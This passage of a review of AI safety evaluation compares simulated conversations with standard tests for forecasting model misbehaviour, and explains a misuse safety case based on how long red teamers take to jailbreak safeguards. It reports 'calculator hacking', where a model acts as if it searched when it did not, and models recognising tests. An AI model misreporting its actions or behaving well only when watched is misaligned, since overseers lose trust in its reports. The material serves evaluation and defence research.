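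Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the categories that both methods covered, these tests predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. This is direct evidence that difficult test prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

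For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated and real software, which they consider fixable.

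Simulated conversations also look much more like real use to a model than traditional tests do. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of the traditional ones. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones. Using simulated conversations therefore reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

But the study only checked rates high enough to measure in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but a model's new ability could still create dangers that no old conversation would reveal. Jones and colleagues do forecast beyond the size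 of their tests, but they checked their forecasts against machine-written queries, not real use.

### From attackers' time to estimated risk

For deliberate misuse, a developer may care more about how many people will manage to cause serious harm than about the failure rate per request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this number from the time red teamers need to get past the safeguards.

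Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to carry out a particular kind of attack. Red teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many they get and how long they take. A separate test measures how much time account bans would add. The developer combines these figures with experts' estimates of how long would-be attackers would persist:

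$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the harm from a successful attempt. p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by making each level of success take longer. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates R for a world without the model and subtracts it.

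For example, suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that takes 100 days with an unprotected model, and those who persist long enough succeed 20% of the time. If half would persist for 100 days, the expected number of successes is one a year. If safeguards add another 100 days and only one person in ten would persist for 200, the expected number falls to 0.2. If there would have been 0.05 successes a year without any AI, the protected model adds 0.15.

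The estimate depends heavily on f(t), and nobody has good data on how long people planning mass murder would spend trying to get help from a chatbot. The red teamers must also be at least as capable as real attackers, and their requests must be representative of what attackers would ask. The model treats attempts as independent, which is doubtful because one person can publish a jailbreak for others to use. It also assumes that AI affects the risk only by saving attackers time, although AI might also persuade more people to try. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious figures. They describe their work as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

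The safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on, which wasn't true for Anthropic's contractors. It must also remain valid after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Under the proposal, the developer keeps paying red teamers and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case only because the imagined attack takes a long time, and it would be far too slow for an attack that needs one answer from the model and an afternoon.

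Anthropic has some of the data that such a calculation needs. The four people who got through all eight questions in its public challenge of February 2025 needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). If safeguards added only 50 hours to a project lasting several months, few determined attackers would give up, and the estimated risk would hardly fall. The 50-hour average probably understates the protection, because it leaves out everyone who failed, and most novices would be slower than the winners. But the winners did not risk being banned, and the classifiers that Anthropic later released were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat.

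Anthropic didn't use these hours to estimate risk. It wrote that confident figures for the risk of catastrophic harm were "not currently feasible", and argued instead that its safeguards are significant obstacles to the most likely attacks. It also relies on fixing flaws as they are found, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, though a fundamental weakness could take months to fix.
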